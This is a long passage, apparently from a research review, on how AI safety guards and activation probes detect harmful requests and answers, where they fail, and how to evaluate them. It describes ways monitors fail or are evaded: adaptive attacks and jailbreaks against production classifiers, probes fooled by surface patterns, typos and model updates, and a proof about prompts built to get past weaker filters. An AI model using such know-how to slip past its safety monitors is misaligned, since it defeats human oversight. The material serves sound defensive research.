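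A probe might only detect that a description is shorter, so Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used. The probe's accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests that the activations reflected the connection between the tool and the action. The experiment doesn't show whether the guards could use this information in their verdicts. It is also unclear whether these are enforcement failures, because most guards have policies about harmful content and may have no rule against using a tool with an incomplete description.

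## Do classifiers that read a model's activations do better?

If a model's activations can contain signs of harm that its output doesn't reflect, developers could train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations instead. The activations can come from either a guard or the chatbot it protects. Probes can match much larger guards when their training data resembles the texts they later classify. On unfamiliar data, they often do no better than a classifier that uses only the text, and sometimes far worse.

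### Cheap to run, but still dependent on labels

A chatbot already computes its activations in order to answer, so the probe is the only extra computation. If the chosen layer has 5,000 activations per token, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 4 billion, or 800,000 times as many. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, calculate a similar ratio, about 760,000, between Qwen's streaming guard and a probe on a larger Qwen model. The saving disappears if the operator runs the model only for the probe.

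The probe still needs labelled examples, because nothing in the activations tells it where a particular policy draws the line.

It also has to turn the scores of many tokens into one verdict. Averaging them works badly on long texts. Suppose a request of 1,000 tokens contains ten harmful ones in a row that each score 0.9, while the others score 0.05. The average is only 0.06. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, use a moving average instead:

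average(*t*) = 0.5 × score(*t*) + 0.5 × average(*t* − 1)

The probe's final score is the highest value this average reaches, about 0.9 in the example. But a long harmless text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate guards fine-tuned on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set included new kinds of disguise and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other models.

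Their measure was a version of AUROC that weights false positive rates between 0.1% and 1% as heavily as those between 1% and 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives the lower range less than a hundredth of the total weight, although a busy service has to keep its false positive rate in that range.

The moving-average probe did about as well as a guard that costs 2% as much to run as the chatbot. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest guard in the test, which costs 0.6% as much. Retraining a copy of the chatbot's last layer as a classifier worked much better than either probe and roughly matched a guard that costs 25% as much as the chatbot. Anthropic keeps the chatbot's design confidential, so the costs it gives for its own methods (0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer) are only illustrative.

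A weak classifier that needs little compute can also select which prompts a stronger one checks. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer this way cut the compute used by the strongest classifier by a factor of more than ten, with little loss of accuracy. However, an attacker who can reliably get past the first classifier never faces the second, and nobody had attacked these probes directly.

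*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports attacks on a production system that uses a probe in its first stage and a probe combined with a separate guard in its second. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run one large guard on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. These results are for the whole system and don't show how well the probe would do alone.

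In an earlier two-stage version, a small guard did the first check and used 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a check that used no compute would have cut the total to about a quarter. The new system uses an eighth as much as the earlier version, so its second stage must also use less compute.

Training for Anthropic's 2025 guards applied an answer's label to every prefix of that answer. The new probe's loss instead gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the label, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later becomes dangerous.

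*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The team therefore changed how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. One design takes the highest score in the text, and another takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

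The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when given written instructions to classify the prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also tried a combination with two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- Above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- Between the two, Gemini decides.

A probe combined with Gemini, which classified 8% of cases, had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put such probes into production.

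Gemini had instructions but no training on the labelled prompts, so the comparison somewhat favours the probes. Anthropic's earlier work found that fine-tuned guards beat a larger model that had only instructions, so a fine-tuned Gemini might have beaten the probes. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Combining many layers

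Most guards base their verdict on the final layer. SIREN, a classifier that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built on general-purpose language models, uses all of the layers:

1. Average each layer's activations over the tokens of the text.
2. Fit a linear probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
3. Keep the activations with the largest weights.
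4. Multiply each layer's selected activations by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well that layer's probe did on validation data.
5. Train a small neural network on the combined result.

With a strict cut-off at the third step, the method kept 571 of 32,706 activations in a small Llama model. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, single-layer probes worked best in the middle layers, where their average F1 reached about 79. SIREN scored 86.7, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba had fine-tuned from the same model.

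But Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven datasets they tested it on, and used the other guards as released. SIREN could therefore learn each dataset's boundary between safe and unsafe. Its largest lead over Qwen3Guard, 12.9 points, was on OpenAI's moderation set, where Qwen3Guard's score depends heavily on whether its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe. Without that set, the average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. A guard fine-tuned on the same seven training sets would have been a better comparison.

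The comparison in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) has a similar problem. The probe scored an F1 of 83.5 on Aegis 2.0 after training on part of that dataset, and the scores for other guards came from earlier papers.

One of SIREN's tests did use an unfamiliar dataset of other models' written reasoning. SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 on that dataset by about 11 points on average when both used 8-billion-parameter models. This is better evidence that the activations help, though the difference in training data could still explain some of the gap.

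SIREN's claimed saving in computation is less convincing. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard uses about four times as much computation as SIREN because it has to write four tokens. But they also assume that the guard stores its earlier calculations, in which case writing four tokens after reading a 200-token prompt should add only about 2%.

### Probes that learned the wrong difference

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

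To find out what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests to change their structure, the probes flagged at most 17%. Simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

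Wang and colleagues conclude that probing inherently relies on superficial patterns. A simpler explanation is that all the harmful examples in their training data came from one source and all the harmless ones from another, so the probes could use any difference in style to tell them apart. One of the harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while the harmless collection, Alpaca, is mostly instructions. A probe that learned to flag questions would miss nearly everything in AdvBench, whose harmful requests are instructions. This would explain why some probes caught almost nothing, which is worse than flagging texts at random.

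When the team asked the models whether a request was harmful, three models classified at least 96.5% of the requests correctly in each of four collections. So the models could identify the harm, but the probes didn't find the information they needed in the activations they read. Asking about harm first can also help a probe. One of Anthropic's probes adds a question about harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations there. It did about as well as the moving-average probe, but the added text means it takes more compute to run.

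### Typos and model updates

A probe can also fail when an unimportant change to the text or the model alters the activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that an ordinary typo greatly changes the activations at the affected token, but the effect fades within a handful of tokens. A probe that reads only that position can give the wrong result even though the model still writes a fluent answer. Reading the activations a few tokens later largely avoids the problem. Earlier research cited in the paper found typos or grammatical mistakes in more than 40% of real requests.

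Updates to the model could be a bigger problem, since they may change the activations everywhere. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by adding small perturbations to embeddings, the lists of numbers that their classifiers used as input. A change of about one degree in direction reduced AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. The classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the errors came with high confidence, so an operator monitoring confidence might miss the failure.

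How closely this resembles a real update is hard to know. If an update added the same numbers to every text's activations, a linear probe's scores would all change by the same amount, so the ranking of the texts and the AUROC would stay the same, although the threshold would be wrong. For a linear classifier to fall to 50%, the perturbations must have affected different texts differently. Real updates may do that, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes could still work after distillation, which is one real kind of change to a model.

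Still, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* sensibly recommends retraining the classifier whenever the model changes. The figures for running a probe don't include this extra work. A guard that reads text doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations, although the chatbot's answers may change.

### Is the probe better than the model's own refusals?

A probe on a chatbot is useful mainly when it catches requests that the chatbot would have answered. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore treated each chatbot's refusals as a detector. They tested 15 models on 1,712 harmful requests and 536 harmless ones, most of them reworded to resemble the opposite class. A model typically refused 4.5% of the harmless requests, and they set every other detector's threshold to match that model's false positive rate.

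The table shows how many harmful requests each detector caught. Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, appears twice because the team read the activations at two positions. The other trained classifiers used 2,000 training examples per class.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
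| Latent Guard, just before the answer | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | 36.0% |
| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 23.9% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

The sentence embeddings come from a separate model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. Classifiers that read the chatbot's activations at the end of the request did little better than classifiers that used these embeddings.

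Latent Guard's 43.9% looks like a clear success for activations. To check what it was detecting, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked at requests that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they measured how well its Latent Guard score ranked the requests it had refused above those it had answered, and combined the results:

Π = AUROC(A) + AUROC(B) − 1

B answered every request that A refused. If the two scores rank texts the same way, then the better that ranking fits A's refusals, the worse it fits B's, so the two AUROCs add up to 1 and Π is 0. A positive Π means that each score follows its own model's decision. Π was 0.04 at the end of the request but 0.23 just before the answer, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting a refusal. The score just before the answer therefore mostly indicates whether the model will refuse.

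Adding labels made the probe less effective there. A linear probe trained on 100 examples per class caught about eight percentage points more than the model's refusals did, but one trained on 2,000 per class caught 2.5 points fewer. The extra labels seem to have made the probe rely less on the refusal signal that had made it successful.

Some of the apparent advantage over refusals also came from how the team identified refusals. It searched each answer for standard phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of the 135 replies to harmful requests that it counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

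Activations had one clear advantage over sentence embeddings. On harmful requests reworded with persuasive arguments, the linear probe on activations at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. This advantage held for all 15 models, but it appeared only with 2,000 labels per class. A better detector would be valuable for these requests because the models refused under 5% of them.

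### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies test their classifiers under very different conditions:

| Study | Test texts | False positive rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Familiar and new disguises, real attacks | 0.1% to 10% | Guards trained on the same data |
| Kramár and colleagues | Longer prompts and new attacks | Part of a weighted error score | Gemini with instructions |
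| Jiao and colleagues | Mostly the same datasets as in training | Not fixed | Guards as released |
| Wang and colleagues | Different datasets | Not fixed | Word counts, and asking the model |
| Mishra and colleagues | Requests reworded to mislead | About 4.5% | Refusals, guards and text classifiers |

The choice of test texts affects the results most. On new examples from familiar sources, all of the probes that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, the AUROC of the linear probe at the end of the request fell to 0.81, even with the largest training set. This drop is serious but much less severe than the failures in *False Sense of Security*, probably because the training set also included harmless requests that sounded harmful and harmful ones that didn't.

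Differences in false positive rates also make it hard to apply one study's results to another. A rate of 4.5% would be far too high for most large services, and the Anthropic production system flags 0.05% of its traffic. Mishra and colleagues had 536 harmless requests, and 0.05% of that is about a quarter of one request, so their test can't show which detector would be best at such a low rate. They also tested only probes that read a single position, while the Anthropic and Google systems combine scores from many tokens.

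Probes look best when compared with guard models that weren't trained on the same labels. When both are trained on the same labels, probes mainly save money. Cunningham and colleagues found that a large enough fine-tuned guard model was more accurate than a probe.

### When activations add something

Guan and colleagues compared activation probes with text guards on answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They trained four probes and fine-tuned one text guard on data from the same public collection, and used Qwen3Guard as released. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, slightly below the fine-tuned text guard's 0.995 and Qwen3Guard's 0.996.

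The gap was much wider at a fixed threshold. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless answers in a separate set. On the test answers, the fine-tuned guard and a probe that averages scores over short stretches of text both caught 92.8% of the harmful answers. But the guard flagged only 0.2% of the harmless answers, while the probe flagged 6.8% despite its AUROC of 0.97.

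The same probe did better when it judged answers while the model was still writing them. It caught 91.3% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more, 94.8%, and raised its first alarm earlier, but wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers. The fine-tuned guard caught only 57.5% of the harmful answers.

Checking every token with a large guard takes a lot of compute, so a probe is a good choice for this task if the operator has access to the chatbot's activations. An operator who buys access to someone else's chatbot usually can't see its activations and has to use a guard that reads text.

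A monitor can also help when a chatbot's own refusals have become unreliable. Guan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on ordinary harmless instructions. The fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 50%. Blocking the answers that a probe flagged reduced it to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of the separate 32-billion-parameter model, which the team ran on each conversation. This took more computation than reading the chatbot's own activations, but it avoided relying on the weakened chatbot.

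A probe on a chatbot's activations can detect only what the chatbot represents. Each of the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely answered between 366 and 568 of 750 persuasively worded harmful requests that neither Latent Guard, at either position, nor Llama Guard 3 flagged. More varied labels might help a probe find signs of harm in some of these requests, since the probe with 2,000 labels per class handled persuasion better. But if the activations contain no readable sign of harm, better labels won't help the probe, and the operator needs a separate guard that is better at recognizing harm in the request.

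## Which failures can no set of labels correct?

Some of a classifier's errors would remain even with unlimited, perfectly labelled training data, because the text may not contain the information needed to judge it, or judging it may take more computation than the classifier has. Other errors come from harms nobody had thought of, or from a policy that has changed since the labelling. New labels can correct those errors, but only after someone has noticed the problem and decided what the labels should be.

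### Requests that need more context

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to get into a locked phone. 950 have forgotten their own passcode and 50 want to read a partner's messages, but they all type the same question. A classifier whose only input is the question must either block all 1,000 requests or allow them all. More labelled examples would make its estimate of the 5% more precise, but would not help it distinguish the two groups.

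Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier message. "Make it sound more official" is harmless if "it" is a complaint to the council, but harmful if "it" is a fake message from a bank. The operator can give the guard the whole conversation, and developers can train it on conversations that end with the same request but need different verdicts. The user's purpose is harder to supply, since users can lie about it. For some subjects, an operator can verify users' identities outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes plans to give vetted institutions fuller help than the public gets.

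The verdict can also depend on an answer the chatbot hasn't written yet. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A language model then labelled whether each answer complied with a malicious aim. Its labels matched one human annotator's on 93% of a sample of 1,050 and another's on 95%.

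Only 3.66% of the 41,944 prompt-and-answer pairs were harmful. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. Any guard that reads only the prompt and doesn't know which model will answer has to treat all seven answers to a prompt alike. Even if it flagged exactly those 509 prompts, it would flag about 3,560 pairs, of which 1,535 are harmful, a precision of 43%.

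That limit comes partly from the test's design. An operator usually protects one chatbot, and a guard could learn from labelled examples which prompts that chatbot handles badly, at least until the chatbot is updated.

The team fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete answers, then tested them with and without the answers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which guessing would score about 0.04, and the precision at a threshold chosen separately for each kind of input:

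| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 7% | 75% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 49% | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | 0.44 | 0.68 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |

Recall also rose for all five classifiers. None of them was trained on prompts alone, so the first column probably understates how well a classifier can do with only the prompt. Llama Guard 3's score of 0.05 certainly does, since the other four scored much higher on the same prompts.

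A classifier can get most of this benefit from the early part of an answer. With the first 30% of the answer, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC with the whole answer, and for four of them, most of the gain came in the first 10%. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no answer to about 0.78 at 30%.

Some of that early signal is probably the wording of refusals. Most harmless answers to malicious prompts are probably refusals, which tend to be recognisable from the first sentence, so a classifier could do well by using the same shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard. Mishra and colleagues also didn't run a complete system that stops answers partway through, so it is unclear how many harmless answers such a system would cut off, or how much harmful text users would see first. The team suggests holding back the opening of each answer until the first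 check is done, and still screening prompts for the most severe kinds of harm.

### Guards with less computing power than the chatbot

Even when a request contains all the necessary information, a small guard may not have enough computing power to extract it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can put some harmful prompts beyond the reach of any weaker filter. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

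- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- Its developers can send the model prompts and study the answers, but the filter can't read the model's parameters or activations when it is in use.
- The filter has to let through nearly all harmless prompts, and there are a great many of these. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- Certain cryptographic problems really do take as much computing time as researchers believe.

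Under these assumptions, there is a model for which someone can produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof covers every filter within the computing-time limit, however many labelled examples its developers used.

The theorem applies to a model that the researchers designed for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that any chatbot in use has this weakness. The prompts are also deliberately built to be indistinguishable from harmless text. Most harmful requests in ordinary traffic are not like that, and the theorem gives no error rate for them, so a small guard could catch 99% of them without contradicting it.

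Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on answers can fail even when it has more computing time than the model, but only if the harm itself is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. This is fair if "safety" means a guarantee against every possible prompt, but most operators want a guard that makes harmful answers rarer, and the theorems don't rule that out.

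The obvious remedy is a stronger guard. The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a guard with as much computing time as the chatbot, but such a guard could double the cost of the service, and its developers would have to make sure it was trustworthy too. The theorem also doesn't apply to a probe on the chatbot's activations, because it assumes that the filter has no access to them. This doesn't prove that a probe would work.

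NIST, the US government's standards institute, has announced a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every attacker who adapts to it. NIST recommends that organisations keep monitoring and updating their defences. But an update can only address a problem someone has found, and some harmful texts look entirely ordinary, so they may go unnoticed.

### Harms that were missing from the training data

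Guards can often recognise harms that their training data left out. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes removing four of WildGuardMix's risk topics from a guard's training data. The guard still detected three of them about as well as before, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. This drop is roughly what one would expect, because a request to reproduce a novel has little in common with requests about weapons or fraud.

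Specialised subjects don't always require specialised labels. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The benchmark tests each classifier together with a chatbot, so the chatbots' refusals may account for some of the blocking.

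Other new harms get past most guards. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe three that customers of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, encountered in 2026. The table shows F1 before and after the company trained its guard on examples of each:

| New harm | Sangfor's guard, before | Sangfor's guard, after | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
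| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 21.2 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 55.4 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 63.2 |

Labels corrected these failures very well once people knew about them. For each harm, language models wrote about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless texts on the same subject. The update took about 16 hours, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff had previously needed by hand. The results come from the company's own product and mostly from its traffic, so they may not apply to other guards.

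Finding such gaps was harder. Ming and colleagues report that they learn of them mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. The team also searches automatically by measuring how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, people decide whether it represents a new harm. A rival system retrains only when it detects anomalous text, and neither kind of misinformation triggered retraining because the texts looked normal.

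Some of the low scores on territorial sovereignty may reflect differences in policy rather than a lack of knowledge. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 out of 100 on that set, but Meta's policy may not forbid such texts.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 new problems that arose over two months. The exception involved a language with little training data. The models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, so the thousands of labelled texts they could produce would not be good.

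### What experts can and can't label

When language models don't know enough, developers can ask human experts, but this is slow. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, had three PhD candidates assess answers to 173 dangerous scientific questions. Each answer took an average of 1.47 hours, plus review time. At that rate, 10,000 training examples would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

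The experts agreed only moderately on how harmful an answer was overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.81) and how much the answer added to what was already public (0.77). So they mostly saw the same things in an answer but weighted them differently. A policy could resolve that difference by stating how much each factor counts.

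Narrower questions also helped a language model acting as a judge. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how much an answer added to public knowledge, its agreement with the experts was 0.40 on a similar scale. Agreement rose to 0.72 when they had it search for each technical claim separately.

This approach doesn't work for every subject. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight factors, using shared instructions. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings. For example, one put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person talking.

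The difference probably lies in what the experts had to judge. A chemist can check whether a procedure would work, but a psychiatrist has to guess how a stranger will react to a message. More psychiatrists would still have to guess because, as Jafari and colleagues point out, the same answer may help one person and harm another, depending on things the evaluator can't see.

Expert review is therefore most useful for a small number of difficult cases with checkable answers, and even these may need more than one expert. OpenAI reports that most people who are good at breaking models can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and that most biologists have little experience of breaking models, so it pairs people from the two groups.

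Developers can also limit what the chatbot provides, so that less depends on the guard. OpenAI trains its models to answer the public's questions about sensitive biology in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems. If the guard misses a dangerous request, the answer should be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. The drawback is that a student with a legitimate question also gets a vaguer answer.

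### When the policy changes

A change of policy can make a correct label wrong. Suppose a company used to allow gambling tips and now forbids them. Its training data contains 300 examples of gambling tips labelled "safe", and its developers add 100 new ones labelled "unsafe". If the classifier can't distinguish the old examples from the new ones, it minimises its loss by giving "unsafe" a probability of 25%, so with a threshold of 0.5 it allows all gambling tips. Another 100 new examples would raise the probability only to 40%. Deleting or relabelling the 300 old examples would solve the problem.

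Relabelling works, but it can take a lot of effort. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 examples from nine public datasets under a new policy with 15 categories of harm. Three language models agreed completely on 20,133 of them, and people had to settle the other 12,327. The team then fine-tuned existing guards on most of the new labels but held back two of the nine datasets. The scores below are F1 for naming the right categories of harm:

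| Guard | As released | Fine-tuned, familiar datasets | Fine-tuned, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 13.8 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 37.5 | 71.8 | 23.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 48.4 | 71.1 | 44.3 |

All the datasets were labelled under the new policy, so the lower scores in the last column come from differences in the texts. The guards had learned how the policy applied to familiar kinds of text, but much less about how it applied to other kinds.

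The alternative is a guard that reads the policy at run time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. This works only if the guard has learned to follow the policy it is given, and training on ordinary safety labels does little to develop that ability. In *DynaGuard* (2025), such training raised a Qwen model's F1 from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard's test set, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a test with custom policies.

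Training on examples in which the policy itself varies seems to work better. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that such training raised a model's average F1 on images under changing policies from 20.6 to 76.9, although it started with a general-purpose model rather than a guard. Llama Guard's developers varied the policy only by removing or renumbering whole categories, but the training data for *AdaGuard* (2026) also includes examples that keep the conversation the same and change a single permission or exception. This kind of training still needs labels, but they teach the guard to apply policies in general, so they don't all become obsolete when one policy changes.

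*LiSA* (2026) proposes handling small changes without updating the guard's parameters. It turns users' reports of wrong verdicts into a memory of rules for the guard to use. Because users can be mistaken, the system applies a broad rule only when enough reports support it.

None of these studies compares relabelling with a policy-reading guard on the same policy change. A policy-reading guard is the more practical choice when rules change every few weeks or differ between customers. When the policy is stable and traffic is heavy, a small guard fine-tuned on fresh labels may well be cheaper and more accurate. With either approach, someone has to relabel the test set, because a guard that follows the new policy will score lower against the old labels.

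## How should a guard be evaluated?

The most informative test of a guard uses the threshold at which it will run in service and a similar mix of texts. Many published scores come from test sets in which a large share of the texts are harmful. Harmful texts are rare in ordinary traffic, so with the same error rates, a much larger share of the texts the guard flags will be harmless.

### When harm is rare

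Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is only 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same guard would have a precision of 99%.

The general rule is:

correct flags / false flags = (harmful texts / harmless texts) × (recall / false positive rate)

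The last ratio is 90 for this guard. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, it makes 90 correct flags for every false one. With 999 harmless texts for every harmful one, it makes 90 correct flags for every 999 false ones. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

This calculation assumes that the error rates from the test also hold in deployment, which they may not. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) checked this for a classifier that finds faults in software workflows. The benchmark's error rates predicted 77.9% precision on older real workflows, but the actual precision was 71.7%, and the false positive rate rose from 9.5% on the benchmark to 14.9%.

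An operator can measure precision in service by labelling a few hundred flagged texts. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, 989,110 requests pass and only 100 of them are harmful, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen ones would have a 90% chance of finding no harmful request.

A guard's recall can't be calculated from the share of traffic it flags either. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of its traffic, or 500 requests in a million, so its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But if 1,000 requests in a million were forbidden, the system would miss at least half of them, and if only ten were forbidden, it might catch them all.

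### Why F1 and AUROC can choose the wrong guard

Here are two invented guards, tested first on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts and then on traffic in which one text in 1,000 is harmful:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 6% |
| F1, half of texts harmful | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| F1, one text in 1,000 harmful | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| False alarms per million texts | 9,990 | 59,940 |

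Guard B scores higher on the balanced test, but in deployment it raises six times as many false alarms and catches only 90 more harmful texts per million.

AUROC has a different weakness. It averages recall over every false positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Suppose one guard catches no harmful texts at false positive rates below 1% and 98% of them at all higher rates, which gives it an AUROC of 0.97. Another catches 60% of harmful texts with no false positives, and its recall rises linearly to 100% as the false positive rate rises to 100%. The second guard's AUROC is only 0.80, but it is far more useful to an operator who can accept a false positive rate of at most 0.5%.

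Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this problem. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data and tested it on nine sets of requests and answers, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, the guard caught 76.9% of harmful texts, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When the researchers limited that rate to 1%, the guard caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

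Reasoning seems to cause this by making the guard very confident, even when it is wrong. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe before it began reasoning and 99% by the end. Harmless texts with such high scores are hard to separate from harmful ones by moving the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for a guard that also reads images. With reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. So GuardReasoner's higher F1 may not help a service that can tolerate few false alarms.

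Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve this. Chegini and colleagues tested one general-purpose model answering without reasoning. At the 1% limit, its average recall was 30.6% when they used the probabilities of the verdict tokens, but 10.0% when they used its stated confidence.

A precision-recall curve shows the trade-off at every threshold. Suppose raising Guard A's threshold lowers its recall to 60% and its false positive rate to 0.05%. Its precision in the million requests then rises from 8% to 55%. On the curve used for AUROC, a change in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% is barely visible. But a precision-recall curve is useful only if the test set has a realistic share of harmful texts or the evaluators adjust for the difference.

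Measuring very low false positive rates also takes many harmless texts. If a guard flags none of 250 harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such texts with none flagged.

### What benchmark averages hide

Public benchmarks combine test sets built for different purposes. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses eight, including ToxicChat's real user queries, WildGuard's test examples and OpenAI's moderation set. Each has its own policy and its own share of harmful texts, so a guard's average score across them doesn't show how well it would perform on any particular service.

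GuardBench is a public benchmark with a leaderboard for guards. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. An independent leaderboard is better evidence than a developer's own tests, but an operator still needs to know what kinds of errors a guard makes. Artificial Analysis, which compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, uses average F1 over three open datasets as its main score, but also reports recall and the share of harmless texts each guard allows.

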